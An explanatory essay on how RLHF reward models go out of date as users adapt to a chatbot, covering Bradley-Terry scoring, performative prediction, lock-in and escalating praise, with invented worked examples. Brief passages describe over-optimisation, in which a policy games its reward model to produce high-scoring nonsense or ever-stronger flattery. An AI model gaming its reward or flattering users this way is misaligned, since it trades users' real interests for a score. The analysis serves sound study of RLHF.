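# Frozen and refreshed reward models when the audience adapts to the system

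## What a reward model records and how it goes out of date

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments to adjust a language model. After its initial training, a language model continues text in the style of its training data, including the bad text. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. In RLHF, raters, most of them paid workers, compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts from an output's text how well people will receive it. They then train the language model, which researchers call the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

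Raters give their judgments at one time, but the people who use the finished chatbot, its audience, see its outputs for months afterwards. They may tire of a phrase that pleased them at first or grow fond of one that seemed odd. If developers leave the reward model unchanged (a frozen reward model), its scores still reflect reactions from before anyone had used the system for long. If they gather new reactions and retrain it (re-collection), the scores become more current, but the system's own outputs will have helped shape those reactions. Retraining might correct the mismatch, or it might speed up a drift in the outputs. Judging which is more likely requires knowing what a reward model records.

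### From comparisons to scores

A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into numbers, developers usually assume a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on RLHF, sets it out as follows. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

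P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is 0.69, so the formula predicts that 69 raters in 100 will choose A. Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. For each comparison, the developers compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. They then adjust the reward model to make the average loss as small as they can. If 69 raters in 100 choose A, a gap of 0.8 gives the lowest average loss. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that produces a single number at the end of an answer, so it can also score answers that no rater saw.

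The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that people have changed their order of preference, but not that they like every answer less. Suppose people grow tired of a chatbot and every answer loses half a point in their eyes. The gap between A and B is still 0.8, and 69 people in 100 still choose A. A developer who collected fresh comparisons and retrained would get the same reward model back.

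Comparisons also carry little information about how much better the winner was. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a rater always values type A answers at 1. The same rater values type B answers at 10 on 40 per cent of occasions, but overlooks their merit and gives them 0 on the rest. The comparisons favour A, although B is worth 4 on average. Some interfaces ask for strength of preference. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training, as Lambert notes in his textbook chapter *Preference Data*. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term to the loss function for how strongly raters preferred the winner, and the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing returns.

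An answer's score means little without reference to the answers it was compared with. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) compares the score to an Elo rating in chess, which measures a player's strength against a particular pool of opponents. The paper shows that even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the answers that raters compared. It proposes using a preference model instead, which takes both answers as input and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. This removes most of the dependence on the pool, but the estimate still depends on the date because it reflects people's preferences at the time of the survey.

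### Training the policy

Once the reward model exists, developers can train the policy without asking people anything further. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, ran this loop for two million episodes. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty:

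objective = average r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy, reference)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Casper and colleagues observe that without such a penalty, language models in this kind of training often end up producing nonsense that scores well.

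In rejection sampling, a simpler procedure, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, score them all with the reward model, and train the policy to imitate the best one. In one of Lambert's illustrations, four answers to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first goes into the training set. If people have since come to prefer the third, nothing in the procedure would reveal it. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy directly on the comparisons. They have no separate reward model to freeze, but the comparisons can go out of date in the same way.

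### Three causes of mismatch

A reward model's scores can stop matching people's reactions even when nobody's taste has changed. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores well, its outputs become less like the ones raters compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why collecting more of the original comparisons does not fix this. The fitted reward model is the best available approximation to human judgment on the starting policy's outputs, but it is a worse approximation on a later policy's outputs. The direction in which it pushes the policy is then also less accurate, and training may never reach the best policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) adds that reward models tend to be poorly calibrated at the top of their range,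 which is where training sends the policy. If developers keep training anyway, the result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while human approval stalls or falls.

The standard remedy is to have people rate the new outputs. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model once at the start and retrained it 19 more times as the policy changed. Fresh labels mattered for summarising text but not for simpler style tasks. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected new labels routinely in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They used their best policy to collect comparisons from crowd-workers, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. Both teams wanted a reward model that stayed accurate on the policy's current outputs. Neither procedure measured how months of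 use change an audience, because the fresh labels came from people hired to rate outputs.

New ratings may also disagree with old ones because different people gave them, or because the same people answered a different question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites a large literature on surveys in which small changes of wording alter the answers. It also lists different questions a rater might face about the same output, such as whether it fits company policy, whether most people would find it offensive, and whether the system should be able to produce it at all. A rater could consistently say that most people would not find an output offensive and that the system still should not be able to produce it. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no public research on how the framing of instructions affects the result. The pool of raters would also differ from one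 firm to another. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the researchers tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time, and about half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals.

Such changes happen within weeks during routine data collection. Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data as six weekly deliveries. The first deliveries serve largely for calibration, as the buyer and supplier narrow down the goals and the method, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of these early batches. Average ratings could easily show a trend over those six weeks that has nothing to do with users. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, also ask whether labelling many examples in a row shifts a person's preferences. If it does, raters adapt too, but to a series of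 paired answers that ordinary users don't see.

Audience adaptation occurs only when the same people react differently to the same output over time because of their exposure to the system. A repeated feature may lose its appeal, which is called habituation, or become more appealing as it grows familiar, which is called the mere-exposure effect. The stale-reward mismatch is the resulting gap between a frozen reward model's score and the audience's current reaction.

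Several authors have said that preferences change and that reward models do not account for it. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says that preferences drift "during and after labeling" and calls this a problem for collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly later. The 2023 paper by Lambert and his co-authors lists, among RLHF's assumptions, that such shifts do not make a reward model less useful as a training target. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that developers learn preferences from fixed datasets and then apply them to people whose needs change, as when a novice gains expertise and wants less explanation. These arguments concern drift in general, which has many causes. A user may want shorter answers because she has read two hundred long ones from the chatbot, or because she has started a busier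 job. A frozen reward model is wrong about her in both cases, but only in the first did the system cause the change, and only in that case could its next version push her tastes further.

### The repeated-rating test

To isolate adaptation, one shows the same stored outputs again to people who have used the system and to comparable people who have not, and compares their ratings. In its cleanest form the test begins before anyone has used the system. The experimenters save a set of outputs, have everyone rate them, and then assign people at random either to use the chatbot for a month or to do without it. At the end everyone rates the saved outputs once more, under the same instructions and on the same screen. The estimate for a given style is

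adaptation = (users' later rating − users' first rating) − (non-users' later rating − non-users' first rating)

Because the outputs are stored, changes in the policy can't affect the result. Keeping the same instructions and participants rules out a change in the question or the raters. The comparison with non-users controls for anything else that changed people's tastes during the month, and for the effect of seeing the stored outputs a second time, which both groups share.

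*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on shifting moral preferences, argues for following people over time because a single snapshot cannot show whether their preferences change. The comparison group and a fair number of participants are just as necessary. Casper and colleagues report that raters in three well-known RLHF projects agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63 to 77 per cent of the time. One person's changed answer is therefore weak evidence that their preferences have changed. Participants should also rate each output separately, since pairwise choices alone would miss a general loss of interest, as explained above.

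Outside an experiment, it is hard to find comparable groups of people who have and haven't used a chatbot. People who still use one after a month are disproportionately those who liked it, so comparing them with people who never signed up mixes adaptation with self-selection. People who have never used any chatbot are also becoming scarce, and those who remain are unlikely to resemble the users. Researchers may have to compare heavier and lighter users instead, or users of two versions of the system with different styles. These comparisons measure the effect of the difference in exposure rather than the effect of exposure itself.

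In an invented example of what the test can reveal, people rate two styles of answer, A and B, from 0 to 100.

| | First contact, both groups | A month later, users | A month later, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 70 | 62 | 69 |
| Style B | 62 | 66 | 62 |

Style A lost 8 points among users and 1 among non-users, so habituation accounts for 7 of the 8 points. Style B gained 4 points among users and none among non-users, so its gain is due to mere exposure. A led B by 8 points at first contact but now trails it by 4 among users. A frozen reward model still rates A 8 points higher and keeps training the policy towards it.

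How strongly the policy favours style A depends on the penalty. Suppose that the reference model uses the two styles equally often, and treat rating points as reward. The objective then has an exact solution, in which the odds of A against B are exp(gap/β). With β at 10 points, the frozen gap of 8 produces a policy that uses style A 69 per cent of the time, while the users' present ratings would produce one that uses it 40 per cent of the time. With β at 1 point, the policy uses style A almost always under the frozen reward model, but would use it less than 2 per cent of the time under the present ratings. Users then get answers that they rate at 62 when the policy could give them answers that they rate at 66.

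If the change is smaller, so that after a month the users give A 67 and B 64, A is still the better style and the frozen reward model still ranks the two correctly. But it puts A's advantage at 8 points when it is now 3. This hardly matters with a weak penalty, since at β = 1 even the current ratings would have the policy use style A about 95 per cent of the time. The error begins to matter when style A has a drawback that the ratings above do not include. For example, answers in style A might tend to leave out a caveat, making them 5 points worse. An advantage of 8 points would outweigh that loss, but an advantage of 3 would not. Relying on the frozen reward model would then lead to the wrong decision about the caveat, and a developer who checked only whether it still ranked A over B would miss the error.

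### Approval as evidence and approval as quality

Whether users' later ratings are better or worse than their first ones depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne separates standards that hold whatever people believe, such as whether a medication dose is correct, from standards that a community's own views determine, such as whether a tone is culturally appropriate. Approval of a dose is evidence that it is correct. If the rating falls after a month, users may have tired of the chatbot's manner, which would distort the measurement, or they may have learned to catch mistakes that they missed at first. Approval of a tone comes much closer to being what makes the tone good, so if users have come to prefer style B, then B is now the better style for them, and a developer who kept the first ratings would be aiming for a style that users no longer prefer. Most answers have both content and tone,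 and a single overall rating cannot show which of them people have changed their minds about. Coyne recommends collecting judgments on such dimensions separately, for reasons unrelated to adaptation, but doing so would also let a developer refresh the ratings of tone and treat a shift in the ratings of accuracy with suspicion. The developer would still have to decide whose reactions should count, and on matters of style Coyne would give the system's designers most of the say.

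## Theory: when repeated retraining settles down

Each time developers collect new ratings and retrain, the audience adapts to the new policy, and those ratings start to go out of date too. Researchers have studied such loops since 2020 under the name performative prediction. They have worked out when repeated retraining settles down, and found that a developer can learn little about the audience from the fact that it has.

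*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory centers on the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that people would produce after a developer deploys a model with parameters θ. For a reward model, D(θ) would be the ratings that the audience gives after using the policy trained with that reward model.

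Repeated retraining means fitting a model to the current data, deploying it, and fitting the next model to the data that follow:

next θ = the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is measured on the data it brings about itself.

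### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has to predict only one number, the audience's average rating of a style, and that this average depends on the last prediction:

average reaction = 10 + e × last deployed prediction

With squared loss, the best prediction is the average itself, so each new model predicts the average that the previous model brought about. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives these results:

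| e | Successive predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | tends to 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | tends to 6.67 |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | alternates for ever |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | grows without limit |

A positive e could represent mere exposure, where a higher score leads the policy to use the style more often and people come to like it more. A negative e could represent habituation. The stable prediction is 10/(1 − e), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by e. When e is 1.2, the stable prediction is −50. A model that predicted −50 would be correct, but from any other starting point, each retraining moves the prediction further from −50.

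Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the same equation for many items at once. He uses "stable signal" for the part of the reaction that does not depend on the model, which is the 10 here. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. The stable signal comes from the video's quality, and the feedback comes from the platform displaying videos with high predictions more prominently. He shows that two retrainings are enough to calculate where the predictions will settle. In the first row of the table, the prediction rises by 10 and then by 5, so e is 5/10, and the endpoint is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The calculation fails if the stable signal or the feedback changes between rounds.

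### The convergence condition

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness

Sensitivity is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. Strong convexity measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. Smoothness limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. For the squared loss in the example, strong convexity and smoothness both equal 2, so their ratio is 1 and e must lie between −1 and 1 for retraining to settle down.

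The condition is needed because each deployment shifts the data, which tilts the loss and moves its lowest point, where the next model will be. When the condition holds, each retraining changes the model less than the last, and the changes shrink towards zero. Sharp curvature keeps each change small. Without it, a slight tilt can move the lowest point from one end of the range to the other. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which 0 is stable, but retraining from any other starting point jumps between 1 and −1 for ever, however weakly the data respond. If the data respond abruptly, there may be no stable model at all. For example, none exists if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise.

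Reward models usually fail the curvature requirement. Developers train them on comparisons with a form of log loss, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that log loss is not strongly convex unless the developer adds a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters. Hardt proves convergence without strong convexity in one special case. For comparisons, that case requires the log-odds of choosing answer A over B to equal a fixed amount plus e times the last predicted score gap. If the fixed amount is 0.4 and e is 0.5, the gap rises from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7 and approaches 0.8, while the share of people who choose A rises from 60% towards 69%.

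Two neural networks with different parameters can give the same scores, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distribution map in terms of a model's predictions rather than its parameters. This suits reward models better, since a policy responds to their scores.

### Ways to make retraining settle

A regulariser can make retraining converge even when feedback is strong. Hardt adds a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With e = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, retraining converges to 33.3 instead of diverging. But the audience's reaction to a prediction of 33.3 is 50, so the final reward model predicts almost 17 points too low.

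Hardt argues that such errors don't change the ranking of items. If every item has the same e, each settled score is the same multiple of its stable signal. Even if clicks depended 90 per cent on display order and 10 per cent on quality, he expects retraining to settle eventually on quality. Audience adaptation is unlikely to be so uniform. Suppose style A has a stable signal of 10 but people tire of it (e = −0.5), while style B has a stable signal of 8 and people come to like it more (e = 0.5). Without a penalty, A settles at 6.67 and B at 16, so the ranking reverses. Hardt's formula for feedback that varies between items allows for this.

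Keeping old data also helps. The Anthropic team described earlier mixed fresh comparisons with old ones. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest converges for a broader class of problems. In the worked example with e = −1, retraining on only the newest ratings alternates between 10 and 0, while retraining on all the ratings so far gives 10, then 5, and stays at 5. Averaging stops this overshooting, but when e is 1.2 it only slows the growth.

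Farina and Perdomo do not need the sensitivity condition. If a developer keeps the successive models from a suitable training procedure and picks one at random for each deployment, the resulting mixture is stable on average, however people respond. This avoids having to find a single stable model, which can be computationally intractable when feedback is strong. The proof assumes that the models lie within a bounded range. If predictions in the runaway example were capped at 100, the procedure would end up at 100, where the audience reacts at 130. This counts as stable because no permitted model fits those reactions better.

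### Stability, optimality and the audience

A stable model can differ from an optimal one because a model can lower its loss by making people easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. In one version of their example, the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The stable value of θ is 0.25, at which the model correctly predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads. The optimal value is 0.33, at which the model predicts 83 per cent and the true chance is 77 per cent. Its average squared loss is still slightly lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the coin is more biased. An optimal reward model might likewise make its audience's tastes more uniform.

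Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for a strongly convex loss that changes gradually with the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one when sensitivity is low. Optimal models are harder to find than stable ones. A developer can check stability by retraining one model on the data that results from deploying it, but confirming that a model is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

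Both concepts concern prediction error, and neither includes the audience's welfare. In the worked example, people begin with an average rating of 10. Their average rises to 20 when e = 0.5, so they like the style twice as much, and falls to 6.67 when e = −0.5, so they like it a third less. The final reward model is right on average in both cases. A stable reward model correctly predicts the audience it has helped to create, even if that audience is bored. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also shows that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it shapes and still have the highest possible loss on them. Checking a retrained reward model against fresh ratings therefore cannot show that retraining has served users well.

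### When the audience responds gradually

The original theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Habituation breaks this assumption, since people may enjoy a style in the first week and be tired of it by the tenth, even if the model hasn't changed. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the population's next state based on its current state and the deployed model. At the resting point, the population no longer changes under the model, and the model is the best fit for that population.

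Memory makes the convergence condition stricter. For squared loss, the limit on sensitivity falls from 1 to one half. An example from the paper, adapted to the numbers used here, shows why. The average reaction is 10 + 0.6 × the previous reaction + 0.6 × the current prediction. Both coefficients are below 1, but a freshly retrained model predicts the previous reaction, so the previous reaction's total effect is 1.2. The reactions go 10, 22, 36.4, as in the runaway case above.

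In another version of the theory, only part of the population adjusts in each round. Suppose a fifth adjusts each time and the first average rating is 10. With e = 0.5, the ratings go 10, 11, 11.9, 12.7 and eventually reach 20. With e = 1.2, they go 10, 12.4, 14.9, 17.5 and keep rising without limit. Successive changes shrink by 10 per cent in the first case and grow by 4 per cent in the second, a difference that noise in the ratings could easily hide early on. A small change between two reward models is therefore poor evidence that retraining has nearly finished. Slow adjustment does prevent overshooting, though. With e = −1.2, the ratings swing more and more widely if the whole audience responds at once, but settle at about 4.5 if a fifth adjusts each time.

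A developer could also leave each model in place until the audience has finished adapting to it. Brown and colleagues tested this in a simulation of loan applicants, where one group responded to the current model and two others to older ones. Waiting reduced the number of retrainings when people's responses were weak or moderate, but took more rounds overall in every setting they tried. Each retraining of a chatbot requires new ratings and another round of policy training, so fewer retrainings might be worth the delay. Brown and colleagues caution that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists or to measure its sensitivity, and they present their guarantees as conditional.

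The theory also usually assumes that the developer sees everyone's reactions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that record outcomes only for people they accept, as when a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Retraining on those outcomes alone can undermine convergence. A chatbot's developer is missing similar data, because people who tire of the chatbot and leave no longer rate it. Retraining might then settle on the tastes of those who stayed.

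### When the world drifts as well

Users' tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, published in June, split the data in each round into a part that responds to the model and a part that does not:

data in round t = (1 − α) × D(θ) + α × outside data in round t

Outside data weakens the feedback. If it makes up a share α of the data, the sensitivity limit below which retraining settles rises by a factor of 1/(1 − α). Suppose e is 1.2 and a quarter of the ratings come from people who never use the chatbot and always react at 10. The effective feedback is then 0.9, and retraining settles at 100. But users react at 130 and non-users at 10, so the stable prediction matches neither group.

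If the outside data keep changing, the stable point moves too. In the worked example with e = 0.5, if the baseline of 10 falls by one point per round, feedback doubles the drift, and reactions eventually fall by two points per round. The retrained model always predicts the previous round's average, so it stays two points too high. Lee and Zrnic prove an upper bound on the excess loss that accumulates under retraining, and this bound grows with the total distance the stable point travels. In their credit-scoring simulations, a larger outside share helped when the outside data were fixed and hurt when they varied at random. Outside drift also makes Hardt's two-step calculation unreliable, and a developer would need something like the earlier comparison with non-users to tell drift from adaptation.

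### The second step, through the policy

In the worked example, the prediction affects the audience directly, but in a chatbot it does so only through the policy's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* includes the whole process, from the reward model to the policy's answers, in the distribution map. It concludes that the map generally fails the sensitivity condition, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a large change in the best policy. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees steady convergence, even if the audience's tastes stay the same.

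The severity of the problem depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose newcomers rate style A 4 points above style B, and A's lead shrinks in proportion to how often the policy uses A, by 8 points if it always does. If the policy uses the two styles equally often, the lead is zero and retraining leaves the policy unchanged. As before, the odds of A against B are exp(gap/β). With β at 10 points, successive policies use style A in 60, 48 and 50 per cent of answers, and the share settles there. With β at 1 point, they use it in 98 per cent, then 2 per cent, then 98 per cent again, which is the kind of cycling that the next section examines.

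The audience is the same in both cases, and each reward model fits the ratings it was trained on. Near an even split, one extra point of lead raises A's share by 2.5 percentage points when β is 10 and by 25 when β is 1. Multiplying these by the 8 points of habituation gives a feedback of −0.2 when β is 10, which is within the limit, and −2 when β is 1, which is beyond it. Training the policy harder against each refreshed reward model can therefore destabilise a loop that would otherwise settle.

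A separate body of theory deals with policies directly. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets the deployed policy change both the rewards and the way one situation leads to the next. It proves that repeated training with a regulariser converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly to the policy's behaviour. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) extends the approach to environments that also depend on their own previous state. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises this work for targeting stable policies, which are suboptimal, and seeks an algorithm that reaches the optimal one. A chatbot's policy learns from a reward model's estimate of people's reactions, so using these results to prove that the full loop converges would also require bounding the error in that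 estimate.

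## Theory: tastes that move towards the system or away from it

The convergence condition limits how strongly an audience can respond before repeated retraining becomes unstable, but the direction of the response also matters. If people come to like whatever they have seen most, retraining makes the policy produce more of it. If they tire of it, retraining moves the policy away from it, towards either a stronger version of the same feature or a different style.

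### When people come to like what they see

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned several effects from psychology into equations and simulated how a recommender system would interact with them. They describe each item, and each user's taste, as a list of numbers, one per feature. The closer the match between the two lists, the higher the rating. Their equation for mere exposure is

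new taste = old taste + g × (item shown − old taste)

When g is 0.1, a user's taste moves a tenth of the way towards every item they see, whether or not they like it. In the simulations, a recommender that always chose the item with the highest predicted rating ended up repeating one item, and the user's taste converged on it.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, published in October, apply the same rule to a generative model that learns from its users' choices. In each round, the model produces K candidates and a user picks one:

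P(user picks x) = exp(τ × r(x)) / sum of exp(τ × r) over the K candidates

Here r(x), which lies between −1 and 1, measures how well x matches the user's present taste, and τ sets how decisively users choose. With two candidates, the choice rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer then trains the next model to reproduce the chosen outputs, with or without some fixed reference data such as real photographs. If users choose from a large number of candidates and there is no reference data, retraining multiplies each output's share by exp(τ × r) and rescales the shares to add up to 1. Users' tastes then move a fraction of the way towards the new model's average output. The process has no separate reward model, but a reward model that matched users' current tastes could choose for them, so the results also apply to re-collection.

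An invented example shows what changing tastes add. Users value style A at 0.6 and style B at 0.5. With τ at 5, their choices multiply the odds of A against B by exp(5 × 0.1), or 1.65. But the first model uses style A in only 10 per cent of its answers.

| Share of style A after each round (%) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes stay fixed | 10 | 15 | 23 | 33 | 45 | 58 |
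| Tastes move a tenth of the way to the outputs | 10 | 15 | 17 | 14 | 8 | 3 |

Style A takes over when tastes are fixed, because users like it better. If tastes change, two rounds of answers mostly in style B are enough to make users prefer B, and their choices then eliminate A. This is lock-in, where outputs and tastes converge on whatever had an early advantage. B's advantage was that the first model happened to produce it more often.

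A frozen reward model with the original scores would produce the first row of the table. Users would prefer B after the second round, but A would keep becoming more common, and by the seventh round they would prefer A again. The stale-reward mismatch would disappear without any new ratings, because the frozen model would have shifted users' tastes to match its scores. Collecting new ratings would instead end with B and an audience that liked B as much as the frozen model's audience liked A.

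Wei and colleagues prove that when all the training data come from users' choices, a mixture of outputs can persist only if users value everything in it equally. Any single output can be an end point, with users' tastes fully aligned to it. They also prove that the process converges to a given output if it starts close enough to it. For two styles with no features in common, this requires the model to already use the winning style in more than 87.5 per cent of its answers. This result therefore covers the final stage of lock-in and does not show that a slight initial lead is enough.

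Outputs can also narrow when tastes stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the same cycle of choice and retraining with fixed preferences, and proves that the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward and loses diversity. If users choose from many candidates, t rounds have the same effect as a single round of RLHF with β = 1/t, so adding rounds is like weakening the KL penalty. A shrinking range of outputs is therefore poor evidence that an audience has changed. When tastes do change, which outputs win can also depend on where the process started.

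### Experiments with simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They simulated the audience, using a list of ten numbers to represent its taste. In each round the model generated 10,000 images, the choice formula selected 5,000, and the model trained on those 5,000. When the audience began by wanting only airplanes, their share rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When it began by wanting only cats, the model moved towards cats. The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, and AG News, a collection of news items on four topics. When the audience began with a taste for sport, over 90 per cent of the generated texts were about sport by round 10.

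Outputs narrowed in these experiments, but changing tastes contributed little. In the main runs, tastes moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the outputs in each round, so after 20 rounds about 82 per cent of the original taste remained, and that taste was entirely for the class that won. The theorem for fixed preferences predicts the same winner, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) found that airplanes also gained share on CIFAR-10 when preferences were fixed. When Wei and colleagues raised the adaptation rate to 30 per cent, airplanes took over more slowly because the audience's taste first drifted towards the even mix of classes that the model was still producing. A more informative test would start with an audience that prefers one class and a model that mostly produces another, as in the table above.

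The equations also assume that tastes always move towards the outputs. A user who has seen a thousand airplanes can only come to like airplanes more, so the model cannot represent habituation. Wei and colleagues support the assumption by citing research in which AI writing assistants changed people's wording and opinions. But people could adopt a chatbot's phrases and still tire of reading them.

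### Mixing in reference data

A developer can counter lock-in by adding the same reference data in every round. If η is the share of training data that users selected, then

next share of an output = (1 − η) × its share of the reference data + η × its share of users' choices

Wei and colleagues prove that if η is small enough, outputs and tastes converge to a single outcome from any starting point. Their bound is very cautious. With τ at 5, as in the experiments, users' choices must make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. They say larger values of η can work in practice. In their test with η = 0.1, the ten classes stayed close to equal shares, whether the audience initially wanted airplanes or cats.

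Simple arithmetic explains most of that result. When 90 per cent of the training data is spread evenly over ten classes, no class can exceed 19 per cent of the total, whatever users choose. With an even split between reference data and users' choices, airplanes settled at around 50 per cent. If the model reproduced its training data faithfully, about nine in ten of the images users selected were airplanes. Users' choices had narrowed almost as far as before, and the reference data kept the other classes in the training data.

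The composition of the reference data therefore determines much of the outcome. In one experiment, the researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 per cent of the output while the audience favored airplanes. When evenly mixed reference data made up half of each batch, these classes ended between 5.9 and 7.7 per cent. A reference set made almost entirely of the four classes met the target while filling only a third of each batch. Like a frozen reward model, such data hold the system to a decision the developer made at the start. They protect minority styles from an early accident, but they also keep the system from adapting fully if users have good reasons to want something else.

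### When people want a stronger dose

People may get used to one level of a feature, such as praise in a chatbot's answers, and want more. In this invented example, people are used to level h, which starts at 0, and they like level h + 10 best. In each round, h moves 20 per cent of the way to the level that the policy shows. Each retraining finds people's favourite level at that time exactly, and the policy stays there until the next retraining. The loss is the squared distance between the level shown and the current favourite.

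The first policy shows level 10. After one round, people are used to level 2, so their favourite level is 12. If the developer retrains immediately, the policy moves to 12, people become used to 4, and their favourite moves to 14. If the developer waits five rounds, the policy stays at 10 while the favourite rises to 16.7. The losses in those five rounds are 0, 4, 13, 24 and 35.

| Retraining | Average rise per round | Mean loss | Intensity after 50 rounds |
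|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 2 | 0 | 110 |
| Every 5 rounds | 1.34 | 15.1 | 77 |
| Every 10 rounds | 0.89 | 38.2 | 55 |
| Never | 0 | climbs towards 100 | 10 |

This is escalation, because each retraining corrects the current mismatch but creates the next one as people get used to the new level. Retraining more often reduces the loss but speeds up the drift. A developer who watched only the loss would choose to retrain every round and would not see that the praise had become eleven times as strong. Someone who first tried the chatbot after 50 rounds would notice immediately, because a newcomer's favourite level is 10 and the praise would be at level 110, which gives the newcomer a loss of 10,000.

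No constant level satisfies this audience for long. People used to level 10 want 20, and people used to level 110 want 120, so staying at either level eventually produces a loss of 100. If the scale ends at 50, a system retrained every round reaches the top after 20 rounds, and the loss then climbs to 100, as it would have at level 10. Retraining only postpones the loss, and it leaves newcomers with a much more intense system.

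A KL penalty can stop intensity from rising indefinitely. In a simple version, the penalty is a quarter of the squared distance between intensity and a reference level of 0. Intensity then settles at 40, where people want 50 and the loss is again 100. The penalty works only if the reference stays fixed. If the developer replaces the reference with the latest policy at each retraining, intensity keeps rising by 1.9 per round.

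Wants escalate without limit only if they rise by a full point for every point of habit. Curmei and colleagues consider unbounded interest in one kind of content implausible and criticise an earlier model for predicting it. They prove that tastes in their own equations stay within fixed limits. Economists have long studied weaker forms of habit. *Optimal Consumption under a Habit-Formation Constraint* (2020) defines habit as a running average of past consumption and uses a number between 0 and 1 to set how addictive it is.

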